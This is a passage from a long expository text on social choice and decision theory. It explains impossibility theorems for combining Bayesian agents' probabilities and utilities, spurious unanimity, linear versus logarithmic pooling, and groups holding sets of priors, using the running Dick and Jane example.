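Designers could also install the same prior in every system. The systems would then share a prior because they were built that way, not because rationality requires it. Identical code would not be enough, because of the flaw in the empty-shell argument. If the code contains the line "my forecasts are more reliable than the other copy's", two identical copies will disagree about which of them to trust. The designers would have to refer to each copy by name and tell each one which name is its own.

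## 1989 to 1991: no Bayesian compromise between two Bayesians

If Dick and Jane have each reasoned correctly from their own prior, neither has to change their beliefs. In *On the Shared Preferences of Two Bayesian Decision Makers* (1989), Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish proved that if the two differ in both their probabilities and their utilities, no Bayesian agent with a probability distribution and a utility function between theirs can act for both and respect every preference they share. As long as both prefer some outcome to another, the only Bayesian agents that meet the weak Pareto condition have exactly Dick's probabilities and utilities or exactly Jane's.

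The proof assumes nothing about how the pair reach their compromise. They may negotiate, toss coins or hire an arbitrator. They may also settle beliefs and tastes together, which Hylland and Zeckhauser's conditions did not allow.

### Closing in on the two members

As before, Dick gives E probability .1 and Jane gives it .3. The prizes are a holiday, a bicycle and nothing. Both members like the holiday best and nothing least, so we assign these utilities of 1 and 0 for each person. The bicycle has utility .1 for Dick and .4 for Jane. E might be that a certain horse wins a race, which doesn't affect how much either of them would enjoy the bicycle.

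An agent that acts for the pair must also prefer the holiday to nothing, so its scale can run from 0 for nothing to 1 for the holiday too. The two remaining unknowns are its probability *P* for E and the value *U* it puts on the bicycle.

Some shared preferences limit *P* and *U* separately. Both members would rather win a holiday if E happens than have a 9 per cent chance of one. The agent must share this preference, so *P* is above .09. The same holds for every chance below 10 per cent, so *P* is at least .1. Both members would also rather have a 31 per cent chance of a holiday, or any other chance above 30 per cent, than win one if E happens, so *P* is at most .3. Comparing the bicycle with various chances of a holiday puts *U* between .1 and .4. On a graph of *P* against *U*, every possible compromise lies in a box with Dick at the bottom left corner and Jane at the top right.

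Other shared preferences limit the two numbers jointly. In the acts below, *e* is a small extra chance of a holiday, and anyone who wins neither prize gets nothing.

| | Act F | Act G |
|---|---|---|
| If E happens | 80% chance of the bicycle, and a chance *e* of the holiday | 21.5% chance of the holiday |
| If E does not happen | 3.5% chance of the holiday, plus *e* | 20% chance of the bicycle |

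When *e* is zero, both acts are worth .0395 to Dick and .1205 to Jane, so any positive *e* makes both strictly prefer F. Jane likes F mainly for the bicycle she would probably win if E happens, and Dick mainly for the chance of a holiday if it doesn't.

For an agent with probability *P* and value *U*, the difference between the two acts is

$$\begin{aligned}EU(F)-EU(G)&=P(.8U-.215)+(1-P)(.035-.2U)+e\\&=(P-.2)(U-.25)-.015+e.\end{aligned}$$

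The weak Pareto condition requires this to be positive, which means that

$$(P-.2)(U-.25)>.015-e$$

for every small positive *e*. The product on the left therefore can't be less than .015. But inside the box, *P* is never more than .1 away from .2, and *U* is never more than .15 away from .25. The product reaches .1 × .15 = .015 only when both numbers are as far from the centre as they can go and in the same direction. That happens at two corners: *P* = .1 with *U* = .1, which is Dick, and *P* = .3 with *U* = .4, which is Jane.

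The agent halfway between them has *P* = .2 and *U* = .25. If *e* is .001, F is worth .069 to this agent and G is worth .083, so it chooses G although both members prefer F. Its probability alone causes this, because when *P* is .2 the product is zero whatever *U* is. Linear pooling with equal weights therefore fails here, however the group values the bicycle. So Dick and Jane can't safely close the gaps in their ranking one at a time by splitting each difference.

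The members lose little in this example. The halfway agent chooses G only while *e* is below .015, so each member loses less than 1.5 per cent of the difference between a holiday and nothing. Whenever this agent overrides a shared preference about these prizes, the members' average loss is at most 3 per cent of that difference. This limit is half the product of their two disagreements, .2 about the event and .3 about the bicycle. It would be about 40 per cent for two people who were .9 apart on both. The theorem shows that a compromise must sometimes override a preference its members share, but a pair with mild disagreements may reasonably accept this.

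### Strong Pareto and the general theorem

A copy of Dick trivially meets the weak Pareto condition, since Dick prefers whatever both members prefer, but it doesn't meet the strong one. Given a choice between a bet that wins a holiday if E happens and a lottery with a 10 per cent chance of a holiday, Dick is indifferent and Jane strictly prefers the bet. The strong condition therefore requires the group to strictly prefer the bet, but a copy of Dick is indifferent. If we raise the lottery's chance to 30 per cent, Jane is indifferent and Dick strictly prefers the lottery, which excludes a copy of Jane too, so no Bayesian agent is left that meets the strong condition.

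The same argument works for any event on which two members' probabilities differ and any prize they value differently once their utilities are on a scale with the same two end points. We build acts like F and G around the midpoint between the members, replacing .015 with half the difference in probability times half the difference in utility. If the member who gives the event the higher probability gives the prize the lower utility, we swap F and G. The agent must therefore match one member on both the event and the prize. If it matches Dick on E, it must match him on every prize the two value differently, and then on every event as well.

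The shared scale requires two outcomes that both members rank the same way, and without such a pair the conclusion can fail. Suppose a concert and a hike are the only outcomes, and Dick prefers the concert while Jane prefers the hike. They still agree about some gambles, such as the earlier one that gives them the hike if E happens and the concert otherwise. An agent respects every preference they share if it has Dick's tastes and gives E a probability below .1, or if it has Jane's tastes and gives E a probability above .3. All of these agents meet even the strong Pareto condition, but they are hardly compromises, since each adopts one member's tastes entirely and exaggerates that member's opinion about E.

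This exception is narrow, because a lottery can serve as one of the two outcomes. When Dick and Jane could also see a film that both valued at 4, they both ranked it below a coin toss between the concert and the hike, and that single agreement is enough for the theorem to apply again.

### Two points with nothing between them

When Dick and Jane cared only about money, any agent with a probability from .1 to .3 respected their shared preferences. Now that their tastes differ too, only two separate points remain from that continuous range. The theorem shows that every agent in between violates some preference they share, as the halfway agent did in the painting example.

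This is awkward for theories that represent unsettled opinions by a convex set, because adding even one intermediate probability–utility pair to Dick's and Jane's can eliminate an agreement. If the group also required the halfway agent's consent, it would no longer rank F above G.

The strong Pareto condition gives Dick and Jane, as a group, preferences that are transitive and satisfy the independence axiom, but no Bayesian agent has a ranking that includes them all. The group's incomplete preferences therefore cannot be completed into an ordinary Bayesian ranking.

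Seidenfeld and colleagues used the result to argue against Levi's theory, which keeps a group's probabilities in one set and its utilities in another, and permits any act that is best under some probability from the first set paired with some utility from the second. Three groups show what this theory leaves out. Each bracket gives a member's probability for E and then their value for the bicycle, and *e* is again .001.

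| Members | What they think of F and G |
|---|---|
| (.1, .1) and (.3, .4) | Both prefer F |
| (.1, .4) and (.3, .1) | Both prefer G |
| All four of these people | They disagree |

In all three groups, the probabilities run from .1 to .3 and the values from .1 to .4, so Levi's convex sets are identical and his test permits both acts. That is right for the group of four, and Levi's model fits them exactly, since every point in the box respects everything they agree on. But the test also permits G for Dick and Jane and F for the second pair, even though both members of each pair reject that act.

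Dropping most of the pairings doesn't solve the problem. Even if the group keeps only the straight line between Dick's point and Jane's, that line contains the halfway agent who picks G. The group could instead permit only acts that some actual member thinks best. It would then never choose an act when everyone prefers the same alternative, but it would have to reject an act that was everyone's close second choice.

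Levi had himself invoked principles of unanimity in 1986, so he couldn't simply dismiss the objection. He answered it in 1999 in *Value Commitments, Value Conflict, and the Separability of Belief and Value*, along with Stephen Leeds's complaint that Levi's criterion gives different results depending on how one divides up the possible consequences. The dispute with Seidenfeld and colleagues depends on how far belief and value can be separated. If they are fully separable, Jane might persuade Dick about the horse without changing his feelings about bicycles. Combining her probability with his tastes is then a possible resolution of their conflict, and it seems premature to exclude it.

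That is a good reason for a single person in two minds to keep the mixed pairs, but a weaker one for two people who have to act today. If Jane persuaded Dick that E had probability .3, he would come to prefer G and they would no longer agree on F, but the group could respond to that when it happened. Until then, a rule that permits G gives up their actual agreement on F for the sake of one they might never reach.

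### A complete ranking that respects both members

Dick and Jane can rank every pair of acts without overriding anything they agree on. They add their expected utilities for each act and choose the act with the higher total. An act has the higher total if both prefer it, or if one prefers it and the other is indifferent. The ranking is also transitive and satisfies independence, so nobody can exploit the pair through a cycle of trades.

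It falls short of the Bayesian model in one respect, which appears when we work out what each prize adds to the total.

| Prize | Dick | Jane | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday if E happens | .10 | .30 | .40 |
| Bicycle if E happens | .01 | .12 | .13 |
| Holiday if E does not happen | .90 | .70 | 1.60 |
| Bicycle if E does not happen | .09 | .28 | .37 |

To the group, the bicycle is worth .13/.40 = .325 of a holiday if E happens and .37/1.60 ≈ .231 if it doesn't. E is only the result of a horse race, and neither member's opinion of bicycles depends on it. The group's opinion does because each member's tastes count in proportion to the probability that the member gave to what happened. Jane's tastes count three times as much as Dick's if E happens, and only seven-ninths as much if it doesn't.

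Suppose they learn whether the horse won and must then choose between the bicycle and a lottery with a 28 per cent chance of a holiday. The group takes the bicycle if the horse won and the lottery if it lost. Dick would take the lottery either way, and Jane would take the bicycle.

A utility function like this, in which an outcome's value depends on the state, is called state-dependent. There are good reasons to allow such functions in general. Mongin's *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* gives the standard example, in which the agent lives in one state and dies in the other, so money is not worth the same to the agent in both. Insurance provides many less dramatic cases. Mongin also confirms that the impossibility disappears if the theory drops every requirement that tastes stay the same across states. Dick and Jane could then compromise by weighting their expected utilities in any proportion.

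But the group's choices no longer determine what it believes, because they reveal only the product of probability and utility in each state. The totals for the holiday, .40 and 1.60, fit a group that gives E probability .2 and values holidays equally in both states. They also fit a group that gives E probability .5 and values every prize four times as much if E doesn't happen.

The same ambiguity affects Dick on his own. His choices fit either a probability of .1 that the horse wins and constant tastes, or a probability of .5 and prizes that are nine times as valuable if the horse loses. The usual theory selects the first description by stipulating that his utility function is the same in every state. Mongin credits Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1990) with pointing out that this stipulation begs the question to some extent, even for someone who ranks the prizes the same way in every state.

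How much the group loses depends on what it needs the model for. Mongin imagines an insurer who knows little about eliciting probabilities, and so asks a panel of experts only which versions of a new policy they prefer. A weighted sum is enough if the insurer needs only a ranking of the policies that respects the panel's agreement, but the insurer can't learn from that ranking how likely a claim is. The city that took its flood forecast from hydrologists and its values from residents would be worse off, because it couldn't update the forecast in the weighted sum while leaving the values alone.

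### When the probabilities can be identified

Karni, Schmeidler and Vind (1983) had already given a method for recovering beliefs from state-dependent preferences in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*. They ask how a person would rank acts if E had some stated probability, such as one half, and require these hypothetical preferences to match the person's real ones within each state. The hypothetical rankings show how much the prizes are worth in one state compared with the other, which makes it possible to infer the person's own probability for E from their real choices.

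Suppose Dick says that if E had an even chance, he would be indifferent between a holiday if E happened and a holiday if it didn't. A holiday must then be worth the same to him either way. In his real choices, he values a small chance of a holiday if E doesn't happen nine times as much as the same chance of one if E does, so his odds for E are 1 to 9 and his probability is .1. If he had said that a holiday was worth twice as much to him when E happened, the same real choices would give odds of 1 to 18, a probability of about .05.

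Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1991), in *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities*, used a version of this method to revisit their theorem. They allowed utilities to depend on the state, but only in a way that keeps them identifiable. Two Bayesian agents can then have a Bayesian compromise only under very restrictive conditions, and in general there is none. This is compatible with the continuum of compromises found by adding expected utilities, because those exist when the theory has neither state-independence nor a substitute for it.

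Dick and Jane's sum has a problem if the group must also answer the hypothetical questions and respect any agreement among its members' answers. Suppose E had an even chance. One act gives a bicycle if E happens and nothing otherwise. The other gives a bicycle if E doesn't happen, and a 1 per cent chance of a holiday if it does. Dick and Jane both prefer the second, since to each of them it is as good as the first plus a small bonus. But the group values a bicycle at .325 if E happens and .231 if it doesn't, so it prefers the first, by .163 to .121.

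The group can't solve this problem by discounting all prizes if E happens, because no single discount works for both bicycles and holidays. If the discount gives a bicycle the same value in both states, a holiday is worth only about 71 per cent as much if E happens as if it doesn't. Dick and Jane agree that holidays are equally good in both states, so the group would override them about holidays instead.

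Special cases do allow a compromise. Let E be rain, and replace the bicycle with an umbrella that both members consider worthless in dry weather. If it rains, the umbrella is worth .1 of a holiday to Dick and .4 to Jane. If the group adds their expected utilities, it can put the probability of rain at .2 and the value of an umbrella in the rain at .325, which is one-quarter of Dick's value plus three-quarters of Jane's. The same weights work in dry weather, since both members value the umbrella at zero. So whatever chance of rain they are asked to suppose, the group's utilities are a weighted sum of theirs, and the group never overrides a hypothetical agreement. This works because their tastes conflict only when it rains, so the shift in influence between them from rain to dry weather makes no difference.

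Mongin's results support the same conclusion. Using the method of Karni and colleagues, Mongin proves impossibility theorems only under stronger technical assumptions than in the ordinary case, so he imposes those assumptions on only some of the states.

The method itself is also open to question, because a person may find it meaningless to ask what they would prefer if they held a probability that isn't theirs. The economist Jacques Drèze objected that it relies on what people say, which he considered unreliable in principle, and that economists should look at what people do instead. Mongin accepts that the method has a conceptual problem but finds the alternatives no better, because they leave the probability partly undetermined, meet the same practical difficulties or depart further from Bayesian theory. Anyone who rejects all such methods can justifiably keep the weighted sum. But they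 must then accept that "Dick gives E probability .1" is partly a convention, and so is the claim that he and Jane disagree about E.

### Larger groups

Goodman extended the analysis of Bayesian compromises to groups with more than two members, which can sometimes reach a compromise when a pair can't. Suppose Mary joins Dick and Jane. She gives E probability .5 and values the bicycle at .1. If the three add their expected utilities with equal weights, a holiday contributes .9 if E happens and 2.1 if it doesn't, while a bicycle contributes .18 and .42. The bicycle is worth .2 of a holiday in both states, so the three can act as a single Bayesian agent with probability .3 for E and a constant value of .2 for the bicycle. This agent meets even the strong Pareto condition. Mary prefers G to F, so the group no longer shares the preference for F that prevented a compromise between Dick and Jane.

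To see when this works, let *w*ᵢ be the members' weights, adding up to 1, and let *p*ᵢ and *u*ᵢ be their probabilities for E and their values for the bicycle. An argument like Harsanyi's shows that any agent that meets the weak Pareto condition must rank acts by such a weighted sum, with no negative weights. The bicycle has the same value in both states exactly when

$$\sum_i w_i p_i u_i=\Big(\sum_i w_i p_i\Big)\Big(\sum_i w_i u_i\Big).$$

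In statistical terms, beliefs and tastes must be uncorrelated across the weighted group. With only two members, the left side exceeds the right by

$$w_D\,w_J\,(p_J-p_D)(u_J-u_D).$$

This is zero only if the members share a probability or a value, or if one of them has no weight. With equal weights it is .25 × .2 × .3 = .015, which ruled out every compromise between Dick and Jane. Mary combines a high probability with a low value, which cancels the correlation between probability and value across Dick and Jane.

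Such a balance is harder to achieve in more complicated decisions because the condition must hold for every combination of a state and a prize. With two states and three prizes, there is one equation, and three members have two weights they can vary. With three states and four prizes, there are four equations. Barring a coincidence, a group would then need at least five members to have any compromise that gives them all some weight, and even with five, solving the equations might require a negative weight.

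## From 1995: Mongin's theorems and agreement for conflicting reasons

Dick and Jane could reach a compromise once Mary joined them, because she combined a high probability for E with a low value for the bicycle. In *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, Mongin (1995) worked out when groups of any size can reach such a compromise, and proved that they can do so only if their members' opinions are related in special ways. Two years later, he questioned a premise of these theorems, arguing that a group need not respect an agreement that its members reach for conflicting reasons.

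### Groups of any size

Mongin's theorems use Savage's framework, which does not take probabilities as given. Savage's axioms imply that a person can divide any event into parts of any relative probability, so the proofs can use events where earlier proofs used lotteries. The members and the group all satisfy the axioms, and the members' preferences are fixed.

By an argument like Harsanyi's, the group's expected utility must be a weighted sum of the members'. Give one outcome a utility of zero on everyone's scale, and consider an act that yields outcome *x* if event E happens and the zero outcome otherwise. With the subscript 0 for the group,

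$$p_0(E)\,u_0(x)=\sum_i a_i\,p_i(E)\,u_i(x).$$

If E is certain, this reduces to *u*₀ = Σ*a*ᵢ*u*ᵢ. Substituting that sum for *u*₀ gives

$$\sum_i a_i\,[\,p_0(E)-p_i(E)\,]\,u_i(x)=0.$$

The members' utility functions are affinely independent if none of them equals a weighted sum of the others plus a constant. The left side can then be zero for every outcome only if every coefficient is zero. So any member with nonzero weight must assign E, and every other event, the same probability as the group does. Members who share a prior can divide the weight among themselves and combine their tastes, but everyone else gets zero weight. If all the priors differ, the group adopts the beliefs and tastes of a single member.

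A similar argument applies when the probabilities are independent, meaning no member's distribution is a weighted sum of the others'. The results also depend on which shared preferences the group respects. The table assumes there are two outcomes that all members rank the same way.

| What the group respects | If utilities are independent | If probabilities are independent |
|---|---|---|
| Shared indifference only | It copies a member's probabilities | It copies a member's utilities or reverses them |
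| Weak Pareto condition | It copies a member's probabilities | It copies a member's utilities |
| Strong Pareto condition | Possible only if all members share a prior | Possible only if all members share a utility function |

When the members' probabilities and utilities are both independent, the group can meet the weak condition only by copying a single member, and it cannot meet the strong condition. In a 1993 working paper of the same title, Mongin attributed the difficulty to an overdetermined constraint, since the group's probabilities, utilities and expected utilities must each be a weighted sum of the members'.

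To see what independence means, add a guitar to the prizes. A holiday is still worth 1 to everyone, and nothing is worth 0.

| | Bicycle | Guitar |
|---|---|---|
| Dick | .1 | .1 |
| Jane | .4 | .1 |
| Mary | .1 | .4 |

These utilities are independent by Mongin's test, which requires that each member have a choice that only he or she cares about. Only Mary has a preference between the guitar and a 10 per cent chance of a holiday. Only Jane has a preference between the bicycle and the same chance of a holiday. Only Dick has a preference between a 25 per cent chance of a holiday and a coin toss that yields either the bicycle or the guitar. If Mary instead valued the bicycle at .25 and the guitar at .1, her utilities would be the average of Dick's and Jane's, and no choice would matter to her alone.

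Without the guitar, three people's utilities can't be independent, because one number describes each person's tastes. In general, independence requires more outcomes than members. The probabilities in the earlier compromise with Mary were also dependent, since the three disagreed about only one event. A compromise that copies no member's beliefs and no member's tastes requires both the probabilities and the utilities to be dependent. It is therefore most plausible in a large group whose members disagree about few events and few outcomes. A small committee with many outcomes to consider may have no such compromise.

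Mongin's 1998 theorems for state-dependent utilities restrict the group's probabilities only in some states. Mongin imagines two holidaymakers who care about different things in good weather, whether it is excellent or fair. One cares only whether they go climbing or canoeing, and the other only whether they have a picnic or a swim. In bad weather, neither cares about any of this. Their utilities are therefore independent in good weather, and the group must take its odds of excellent against fair weather from one of them. The argument doesn't limit the group's probability for bad weather.

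When members' tastes are dependent in every state, the group may not have to copy any one member. In another of Mongin's examples, three members each rule out a different one of three states and think the other two equally likely. The group can give each state a probability of one-third.

### Spurious unanimity

The impossibility proofs all rely on agreements like Dick and Jane's preference for act F over act G. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) denies that a group has to respect such agreements. He wrote the paper in 1997, and it influenced other economists long before a journal published it. Mongin calls unanimity spurious when members share a preference but not the reasons for it. A Bayesian agent's reasons are its probabilities and utilities.

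Mongin's example is a bridge between a poor country with old traditions and a richer neighbour. Some people in the poor country expect the bridge to bring in so many goods and people that the old way of life will disappear, and they welcome this. The others expect only a little extra traffic, which would make life easier without endangering the traditions they love. Both groups want the bridge, but Mongin argues that an international organisation should not treat their agreement as a reason to build it.

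The argument has three premises: whoever ranks options for a group needs reasons for the ranking, the members' preferences are not reasons in themselves, and the ranking may draw only on those preferences and the members' reasons for them. So when the members' reasons conflict, nothing supports either the shared preference or its opposite.

Dick and Jane's agreement on F is spurious in this sense. When *e* is .001, someone with Dick's tastes prefers F only if the probability of E is below about .107, and someone with Jane's tastes only if it is above about .293, so no single probability would lead both of them to prefer F. Mongin shows that in Savage's framework, any two people with different priors who rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways will spuriously agree about infinitely many pairs of acts. Kurata and Nakamura found that spurious unanimity can arise even among members who all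 hold the same set of priors.

### The duel and the 2004 theorem

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, built a theorem on this diagnosis. They start with two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each assigns utility 1 to winning, 0 to no duel and −5 to losing, which is fatal, so each wants to fight if he thinks his chance of winning is above 5/6. Both are at least 85 per cent sure of winning, so each expects to gain at least .85 − .75 = .10. But under any shared probability, their chances of winning add up to at most 1, so they could not both want to fight. With equal weights, the duel lowers the sum of their utilities by 4 whoever wins.

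Gilboa and colleagues argue that society should not use the gentlemen's agreement to justify the duel, though they don't argue that anyone should stop it. Raiffa made a similar point about panels of experts in 1968. Averaging the experts' probabilities and utilities separately can favour an option that every expert ranks below the alternative, and Raiffa thought the averages were the better guide.

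The theorem replaces the usual Pareto condition with a restricted one. An act counts as a lottery if all members agree on the probability of every event that affects its outcome. The group must be indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are, and it may ignore every other agreement. A group that satisfies Savage's axioms, along with a technical condition on probabilities, meets this requirement exactly when

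$$u_0=\sum_i a_i u_i+b \qquad\text{and}\qquad p_0=\sum_i w_i p_i,\quad \sum_i w_i=1.$$

The result for utilities is Harsanyi's theorem. Since everyone can divide events as finely as they like, a theorem by Aleksei Lyapunov guarantees that for any probability we choose, there is an event to which everyone gives that probability. These events provide lotteries with agreed chances, and Harsanyi's proof applies to them.

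The result for beliefs takes three more steps:

1. Suppose every member gives an event probability 1/2. All of them are indifferent between winning a prize if it happens and winning the prize if it doesn't. The group must be indifferent too, so it also gives the event probability 1/2.
2. Suppose each member thinks two events A and B equally likely, but the group thinks A less likely than B. By Lyapunov's theorem, there is an event C whose probability, for each member and for the group, is halfway between that of A and that of not-B. For each member, this is ½[*p*ᵢ(A) + 1 − *p*ᵢ(B)] = ½. For the group it is less than ½, which contradicts the first step. So the group's probability for an event depends only on the members' probabilities for it.
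3. We can construct events like C in any proportion, not just halfway. The function from the members' probabilities to the group's therefore preserves weighted averages, which makes it a weighted sum. The weights add up to 1 because everyone gives the certain event probability 1.

The condition concerns only indifference, so it allows negative weights. Gilboa and colleagues note that stronger versions exclude them. With positive weights, the group also respects every agreement among members who have the same tastes, although the condition doesn't require this.

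Dick and Jane may now adopt a probability of .2 for E and a value of .25 for the bicycle, the compromise that the 1989 theorem excluded. They would still choose G over F in some cases where each of them prefers F, but the restricted condition doesn't apply to that agreement. The weights for beliefs and for tastes can differ, so a city can again take its flood forecast from hydrologists and its values from residents.

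The theorem doesn't determine the weights, so it gives no reason to prefer .2 to .17. The group has a single prior because Gilboa and colleagues assume that it satisfies Savage's axioms, not because the restricted condition leads to one.

### Agreement that hides information

Members can also share a probability for conflicting reasons. Mongin and Pivato (2019), in *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty*, imagine that someone draws a card from a deck with a single Joker, which has a 2 per cent chance of being drawn. Alice privately learns that the card isn't black, and Bob that it isn't red. Each now gives the Joker a probability of about .04, so both would rather bet on an ordinary card. They agree on the relevant probabilities, so Gilboa and colleagues' approach makes the group do the same. But Alice's and Bob's information together proves that the card is the Joker. Mongin and Pivato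 call this complementary ignorance.

A linear pool also gives the Joker a probability of .04. A logarithmic pool of their full distributions gives it 1, because Alice assigns zero to black cards and Bob assigns zero to red ones, which leaves only the Joker. Logarithmic pooling works here only because the evidence is conclusive. When Dick and Jane had each moved from .2 to .3 on separate evidence, their logarithmic pool stayed at .3.

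Talking can solve the problem. In a similar example in Mongin's 1997 paper, two people each draw a ball from an urn that contains few white ones, and put it back. Both then say that the number of white balls drawn is probably odd. An observer should infer that each drew a white ball and thinks the other didn't, so the total is two. If the two people heard each other's opinions, they would infer this too.

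One could reply that the 2004 theorem is about priors, which don't reflect private information. Mongin and Pivato answer that what counts as a prior is partly conventional, since most opinions that matter in economics already reflect some information. But their example doesn't affect the case of Dick and Jane, who have the same evidence and still disagree.

Dietrich calls an agreement indirectly spurious if the members share the beliefs that support it but hold those beliefs because of other beliefs that conflict. For example, two people may both believe that leaving the European Union will damage Britain's economy. One thinks government advisers said so and trusts them, while the other thinks the advisers denied it and distrusts them. Dietrich's theorem on logarithmic pooling excludes every such case by counting unanimity only when the members have identical beliefs about everything.

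Dietrich illustrates the advantage of such pooling with another version of the duel. The first gentleman wins if he is stronger, and the second wins if he is stronger or has a better weapon. The first has the same utilities as before, but the second doesn't mind dying, so he assigns losing a utility of 0. If the group averages their utilities, a win for the first is worth .5 to the group and a win for the second is worth −2.

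| | First is stronger | Second is stronger | Second has a better weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gentleman | .85 | .05 | .10 |
| Second gentleman | .15 | .15 | .70 |
| Linear pool | .50 | .10 | .40 |
| Logarithmic pool | .51 | .12 | .37 |

With either linear or logarithmic pooling, the duel is worth about −.75 to the group, though both gentlemen want it. They then learn that the second doesn't have a better weapon. If the group updates its linear pool by Bayes' rule, the probability that the first is stronger rises to .83 and the duel is worth +.08. If it pools the gentlemen's updated probabilities instead, the probability is .72 and the duel is worth −.19. So a group that used the first method to plan for this news and the second after learning it would plan to allow the duel and then forbid it. With logarithmic pooling, both methods give .80 and +.01.

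Dietrich conjectures that a group can't always update in this way and also meet the 2004 condition, unless it copies one member's beliefs.

### Settling tastes and leaving beliefs open

Pivato and Tchouante (2024) treat a group's utility as an ethical problem and its beliefs as an epistemic one in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*. They see no reason why the same theorem should solve both. Several recent Pareto conditions solve only the ethical problem.

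Mongin and Pivato distinguish uncertainty about which members agree, such as a coin toss, from uncertainty about which they may disagree, such as E. In one of their theorems, the group respects unanimous preferences only about what remains uncertain once everyone knows whether E happened. With their other assumptions, this implies that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities and that everyone has the same probabilities for the coin. The group also has a probability for E, but it need not be related to the members' probabilities. Even if Dick and Jane both gave E probability .2, the group could give it .9 and pay 80 cents for a ticket that both think is worth 20 cents. The group would then override an agreement that isn't spurious, so these axioms need to be supplemented with a separate theory of belief.

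Another of their theorems keeps the full Pareto condition but drops the group's probability for E. Members who thought E more likely then have more influence if it happens, just as when Dick and Jane added their expected utilities. Mongin and Pivato see some reason to reward good predictors and some reason to compensate bad ones, but they also think that luck with forecasts should perhaps not decide ethical questions.

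In *Bayesian social aggregation with accumulating evidence*, Pivato (2022) considers members who keep updating on new information, and counts only the shared preferences that remain stable in the long run. The group's utility is again a weighted sum, and its beliefs need only be weakly compatible with the members'.

Pivato and Tchouante use events to which people assign nearly the same probability despite very different beliefs. Dick and Jane may disagree about tomorrow's temperature, but if their probabilities vary smoothly with temperature, each gives a chance of about 1 in 10 that the sixth decimal will be a 7. The mathematician Henri Poincaré used this idea in 1912 to explain why people can agree about a roulette wheel without understanding exactly how it works. Bets on later and later decimals approach lotteries with agreed chances, and respecting unanimity about these bets is enough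 to make the group's utility a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

A second, independent condition covers acts with only two possible outcomes, where all members rank those outcomes the same way. If the members and the group are Bayesian agents, this condition makes the group's probability a weighted average of the members' probabilities, which would exclude the group that gives E probability .9. A group that prefers another way of combining beliefs can drop the condition without affecting the result for utilities.

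### Should the group discard the agreement?

All these restrictions disregard some unanimous preferences. Ceron and Vergopoulos (2017), in *Aggregation of Bayesian preferences*, object that it is paternalistic to ignore what members believe. They compare the duel with a father who can pay for three years of university for each of his two children, or for eight years for whichever does better in a test. Both children pessimistically give themselves a one-third chance of winning, so each expects 8/3 ≈ 2.7 years from the test and prefers the equal split. Their agreement is as spurious as the duellists', because one of them must have at least an even chance of winning, which is worth at least four years on average. Yet it seems harsh for the father to overrule them because the test yields eight years in total instead of six.

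This example may be appealing partly because people value equality. If both children thought they had an even chance, they would both want the test, but many people would still favour the equal split.

Ceron and Vergopoulos propose a compromise that scores each option by

$$\gamma\sum_i a_i\,EU_i+(1-\gamma)\,EU_0.$$

The first part uses the members' own probabilities and the second uses the group's. With equal weights that add up to 1, and duellists who are exactly 85 per cent sure, the group forbids the duel if γ is below about .95 and chooses the equal split if γ is above .75. So a γ of .85 gives the intuitive answer in both cases. But unless the members share a prior, a group with a γ strictly between 0 and 1 is not a Bayesian agent and still overrides some agreements.

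Mongin extends the argument about reasons to cases without uncertainty. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will end the traditional way of life and make the poor more comfortable. The cynics want the first effect and the sentimentalists want the second, and each group puts up with the other effect. Mongin holds that their agreement on the bridge carries no weight either. This standard seems too strict. It would mean that a couple has no good joint reason to choose a restaurant where one likes the food and the other likes the view. Dick and Jane both prefer a coin toss between the concert and the hike to the film, but their agreement would not count either, because they hope for different results. Harsanyi's theorem depends on agreements of that kind.

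The 2004 condition keeps those agreements because it disqualifies only agreements that rest on conflicting beliefs. Gilboa and colleagues gave the same justification for distrusting some bets, which is that beliefs, unlike tastes, can be mistaken. This is a good reason for caution when members haven't compared their evidence. For example, the duellists might call off the fight if each asked why the other was so confident.

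A more sceptical reply is that the group can't tell which agreements are spurious, because choices alone reveal a member's probabilities only if we assume that the member's tastes don't vary with the state. Dietrich cites the economist Yves Sprumont as a defender of this behaviourist view, which supports the full Pareto condition. The view is less convincing when members can state their probabilities.

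The case for keeping the agreement is strongest for people like Dick and Jane, who know each other's probabilities, have seen the same evidence and still both prefer F. But at the compromise probability of .2, G is better than F by .014 on either person's tastes. If .2 is more accurate than their own probabilities, as averages often are, an agent that chooses G serves them both better than if they chose F themselves. If .2 is only a settlement between two priors, however, the agent overrules their shared preference by using a probability that neither of them holds.

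## From 2006: groups that hold a set of priors

If Dick and Jane have no good reason to settle on .2, their group could keep every probability from .1 to .3 and claim a preference only when it holds at every probability in that range. From 2006, economists studied whether holding a set of priors instead of a single one allows a group to respect everything its members agree on. When members' tastes differ, a set helps only if the members are themselves unsure of their probabilities and their ranges overlap. Otherwise the group still has to ignore a member or override some agreements.

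### Members who judge by the worst case

The earliest results concerned groups that still rank every pair of acts but need not use a single prior. In 2006 the economists Christopher Chambers and Takashi Hayashi showed that when members' beliefs differ, the Pareto condition conflicts with a requirement from Savage's theory. The requirement is that a group that prefers one prize to another must also prefer to receive the better prize if a given event happens, whatever it gets otherwise. Dick and Jane broke this rule when they added their expected utilities. Their total was higher for a 28 per cent chance of a holiday than for a bicycle, but it was higher for the bicycle when they would receive the prize only if the horse won.

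Thibault Gajdos, Jean-Marc Tallon and Jean-Christophe Vergnaud found in 2008 that members who dislike uncertainty cause a problem even when they hold the same beliefs. Suppose Dick and Jane both put the chance of rain between .3 and .7, and both score each plan by its lowest expected utility. They could go to the concert if it rains and on the hike if it doesn't, or they could see the film. Dick values the concert at 10 and the hike at 0, Jane the reverse, and both value the film at 4. Dick's lowest expected utility from the first plan is 3, at a .3 chance of rain, and Jane's is also 3, at a .7 chance, so both prefer the film. But a group that adds their utilities with equal weight values the concert at 10, the hike at 10 and the film at 8, so it prefers the outcome of the first plan whatever the weather.

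The group could add Dick's and Jane's worst-case scores and choose the film, which totals 8 against 6 for the other plan. But it would then want to change its mind as soon as it saw the weather forecast.

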